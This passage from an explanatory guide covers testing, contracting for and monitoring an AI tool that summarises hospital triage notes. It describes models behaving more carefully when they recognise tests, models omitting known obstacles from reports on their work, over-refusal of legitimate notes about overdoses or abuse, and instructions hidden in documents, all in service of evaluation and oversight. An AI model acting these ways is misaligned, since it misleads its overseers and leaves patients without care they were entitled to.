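| The model ignores instructions hidden in documents | Accept with outside evidence, plus a few local tests | Specialist attackers will find more weaknesses than hospital staff |
| The model does well on health questions | Test locally | Exam-style questions differ from hurried notes |
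| The model seldom invents facts | Test locally | The rate depends on the notes and the instructions |
| The model admits when it cannot finish a task | Test locally | A missing file could hide an allergy |
| The model rarely refuses legitimate requests | Test locally | Triage notes often mention overdoses, weapons and abuse |

There is little outside evidence on whether the developer follows its framework. The network could approve the triage tool without that evidence, because the decision depends little on a framework about catastrophes. If it does, it should not count the framework as a reason for approval.

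The claims it has to test locally matter more, because they concern the behaviour most likely to hurt a patient.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the network gives the tool 300 past cases, senior nurses compare each summary with the full notes, and they find no bad summaries. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test supports a rate below *p* at 95% confidence if that chance is 5% or less. Solving for *p* gives

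*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 300 trials it is about 1%, and 1% of 50,000 is 500 bad summaries a month.

| Clean trials | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence | Bad summaries that could remain each month | Reviewing time at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | Up to about 4,800 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | Below about 1% | Up to 500 | 25 hours |
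| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | Up to 50 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Up to 5 | 2,500 hours |

The figure of 500 is an upper limit, and the true number may be much lower. But a poor model can also pass the test without a failure. A model that would produce 250 bad summaries a month has a failure rate of 0.5% and a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. A much better model, with 50 bad summaries a month, would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

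If the nurses find one bad summary in the 300, the test supports only the claim that fewer than about 1.6% of summaries are bad, which could still mean up to 790 a month. If the network then adjusts its instructions to the model, it needs to test them on fresh cases, and to do so after each further adjustment. A clean result on the same 300 cases would mainly show that the adjustment worked on a case the network already knew about.

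The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80% of them, 30,000 trials with no noticed failures support a true rate below 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If two nurses review the same cases separately, the network can roughly estimate how many failures each one misses.

Five hundred bad summaries a month do not necessarily disqualify the model, because nurses make mistakes too. If 2% of their own handwritten summaries leave out something important, they would produce 1,000 bad ones a month at the same volume. The network should have reviewers judge a set of human summaries in the same way, ideally without knowing who or what wrote each one. The model may make fewer errors but worse ones, such as a fluent sentence about a drug the patient has never taken, and a simple count would not show that difference.

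### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose errors in triage summaries give the network a 5% chance each year of a $20 million loss from lawsuits, investigations and lost business. If a check cuts that chance to 2.5%, it saves

(5% − 2.5%) × $20 million = $500,000 a year

on average. The network should therefore pay up to $500,000 a year for the check, if it considers only its average loss.

A small test may provide most of the benefit. Suppose reviewers cost $100 an hour, so that testing 300 cases costs $2,500 and testing 30,000 costs $250,000. If the first 300 cases reveal the worst faults and fixing them cuts the yearly chance of the loss to 3.5%, the small test saves $300,000 a year. If the remaining 29,700 cases cut the chance from 3.5% to 2.5%, they save another $200,000 a year but cost $247,500. The full test would then save twice its cost in the first year, but the additional cases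 would not pay for themselves in that time. They would if the results stayed valid for a second year, which is doubtful for a model that the developer keeps changing.

A check is useless if its result can't change what the network does, as when managers have already announced the launch and would go ahead after a bad result. Before the test begins, the network should therefore write down the highest failure rate it will accept.

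The $20 million also omits harm that the network doesn't pay for. A patient who waits four hours with an undiagnosed stroke may never learn that a summary caused the delay, and so may never sue. Patients have good reason to want more testing than the network's financial losses alone would justify, and a hospital has a duty to consider their losses as well as its own.

### Why can local tests mislead?

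*Unrepresentative cases.* People who assemble test cases tend to choose complete, legible notes from the main hospital. Even a random sample contains few of the patients most at risk. Suppose 2% of patients need an interpreter, which is 1,000 people a month. A random sample of 300 cases will include about six of them. If the tool makes no mistakes on those six, the result supports only the claim that its failure rate for this group is below 39%, so it could still fail up to 390 of these patients a month. If the network tested 300 more cases from this group and found no failures, that limit would fall to about 10 patients a month. It should do the same for other rare groups in which a mistake would be dangerous, such as infants and patients who arrive unconscious.

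A test also goes out of date, because it applies only to the version the network tested, with the same instructions and filters. Comparing new answers with saved ones will catch only some of the changes that a developer doesn't announce. The network can run a standard set of 300 cases on every new version, which would take 100 hours of reviewing a year if there were four new versions. The network should replace some of the cases each time and keep the set private, in case the developer trains later models on them.

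*Models that recognise tests.* OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reported signs that the model recognised tests, which matters for local tests too. Suppose the triage model recognised half of the 300 cases as tests and was careful only with those. Only the other 150 would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the network would not know which ones they were. Even if the model made no errors on those 150, they would support only a failure rate below 2%, or up to 1,000 bad summaries a month.

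This matters more for behaviour that the model could vary, such as skipping a long history or failing to mention that a file would not open, than for limits on its ability. Noticing a test won't help a model read a smudged scan. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so a hospital using either one should test for that.

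The network can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past cases, with the names changed but the spelling mistakes left in, and sending them through the same software as live ones. It can also check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the network sends 1,000 cases twice, once labelled as a test and once exactly as a nurse would send them. The model fails on 5 cases only when they are labelled and on 15 others only when they are not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time, so the network should suspect that the label changes the model's behaviour. But finding no gap would prove little, because the model might have recognised the unlabelled cases as tests too.

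### What should the contract say?

The US government's rules for buying AI contain several terms that a hospital could copy. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires contracts to let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for example every three or six months. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to do so. The tests should use data that resembles what the agency uses in practice and that the vendor cannot see.

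That last condition is hard to meet with a hosted model, because every test case passes through servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The hospital can at least get the developer to promise not to keep the cases or train on them. OMB also allows vendors to run the tests themselves under close supervision, if the results are detailed enough for someone else to verify. An operator that lets the vendor run the tests should choose the cases itself.

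OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds rules for language models. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to ensure that their contracts would require compliance with two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies also ask vendors for their usage policy, a way for users to report problems, and a model, system or data card. A federal buyer should therefore see such a card before signing, but supplying the card doesn't commit the vendor to its findings. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

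For the triage tool, the hospital network should try to get these terms:

- The developer confirms the written list of assumptions and says when one of them changes.
- The network gets 60 days' notice of a new version, and can keep the old one until the new one passes its tests. OMB encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly.
- The developer reports any incident that could affect the network's patients within 72 hours.
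- The network may share its test results with other hospitals. OMB protects only an agency's right to disclose them internally.
- The network can leave without penalty if the developer breaks these terms or weakens a safeguard named in the contract, and it can take its data with it in a usable form.

A single hospital may not get any of these terms from a large developer. It can then look for a software supplier that will accept them and test each version before passing it on. The supplier might charge more, but it would do work that the hospital would otherwise have to do itself.

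### Monitoring

After launch, the network can check a random sample of live summaries each month. Suppose the tool's normal failure rate is 0.5% and reviewers check 200 summaries, which takes them about 17 hours. They would find one bad summary a month on average. If the network investigates whenever they find four or more, it will have a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the failure rate rises to 2%, the network has a 57% chance of investigating in the first month and an 81% chance of doing so within two. The tool may have produced 2,000 bad summaries by the end of those two months.

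The network therefore needs faster signals too. Staff can report errors with one click, and software can compare the number of patients with the number of summaries every hour. The network can also look for patients whom staff first judged low priority but who needed intensive care soon afterwards. Such cases also happen without AI, so the network needs to know how common they were before launch.

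The operator has to monitor its staff as well as the model, because nurses may become less careful once they trust the tool, as the pharmacists did in the earlier example. In a yearly training exercise, the network can show nurses 50 summaries with planted errors, count how many errors they catch, and track whether the number falls.

### What if the model refuses or disappears?

A refusal can be hard to notice. OMB's list of situations in which AI can do harm includes one where a system "silently declines to take an action". If the model refuses one note in 1,000, 50 patients a month will have no summary. Many of them may be victims of overdoses or violence, because their notes look most like the requests that developers train models to refuse. The software should show the nurse a clear warning instead of a blank space, and the patient should keep their place in the queue.

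The whole service can also stop if a network connection fails, the developer retires the model, or a government intervenes, as the Pentagon did when it gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. At 50,000 summaries a month, the hospital network needs about 68 an hour. If a nurse takes four minutes to write one, the hospitals will together need almost five extra nurses on duty at all times. The hospital network can prepare by keeping a list of staff to call in, or by having nurses write full summaries only for the most urgent patients.

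Nurses who have not written a summary for a year will be slower at it, so the network should practise working without the tool, perhaps for one shift every three months. It could also keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. That model needs its own 300 test cases. The network should also check that the two models don't run on the same cloud service, because one failure could then stop both.

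### When should the hospital stop relying on the tool?

The network should agree on the signs in advance, because stopping becomes harder once staff have come to depend on the tool. It could stop using the tool, at least until it has investigated, if any of these things happens:

- The monthly sample contains four or more bad summaries.
- A bad summary contributes to serious harm that staff did not prevent.
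- An assumption of use turns out to be false, for example because night staff no longer open the original notes.
- The developer changes the model without the promised notice.
- The developer won't answer a specific question about a known fault, or withdraws a safeguard that the network cited when it approved the tool.
- A practice shift without the tool goes badly.

The practice shift belongs on the list because a hospital that can't work safely without the tool can no longer act on the other signs. Such a hospital should reduce its use of the tool until staff can manage without it. Anyone in charge of a shift should be able to switch the tool off without asking a committee, and should not have to justify a false alarm at length.

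### Can small operators afford this?

Testing costs small operators more per summary. A rural clinic that produces 500 summaries a month needs the same 300 trials without a failure as a network that produces 50,000 to support a failure rate below 1%, and the review costs each of them $2,500. Over a year, that is about 42 cents per summary for the clinic and 0.4 cents for the network. The clinic may also have nobody who can design a test and no influence over the contract. If only large organisations can meet the standard, small ones may either ignore it or go without tools that would help their patients.

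Bank supervisors have partly accepted this argument. The Federal Reserve generally leaves smaller banks to their own risk management unless their exposure to model risk is unusually high. A small bank's errors may threaten the financial system less than a large bank's, but a missed stroke harms the patient just as much in a small clinic as in a large one.

Small operators can share the work. If 100 clinics each reviewed 300 cases and found no failures, the combined 30,000 cases would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That rate would be an average for the group, and a clinic with unusual patients or poor scanners could do much worse, so each clinic would still need to test some cases of its own. Thirty cases without a failure support only a rate below about 10%, but reviewing them takes half a day and would reveal a tool that fails badly on local notes. A hospital association could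 run the shared test if the contracts let members exchange results.

A clinic can also limit what depends on the tool. If a nurse reads the full notes for every patient anyway and uses the draft only as a reminder, an error is much less likely to do harm, although the tool then saves less time. The clinic could also do without the tool, which takes less extra staff time at a smaller clinic. Writing 500 summaries a month by hand, at four minutes each, takes about 33 hours, or roughly one working day a week. A clinic that can spare that day but can't check the tool should write its own summaries.
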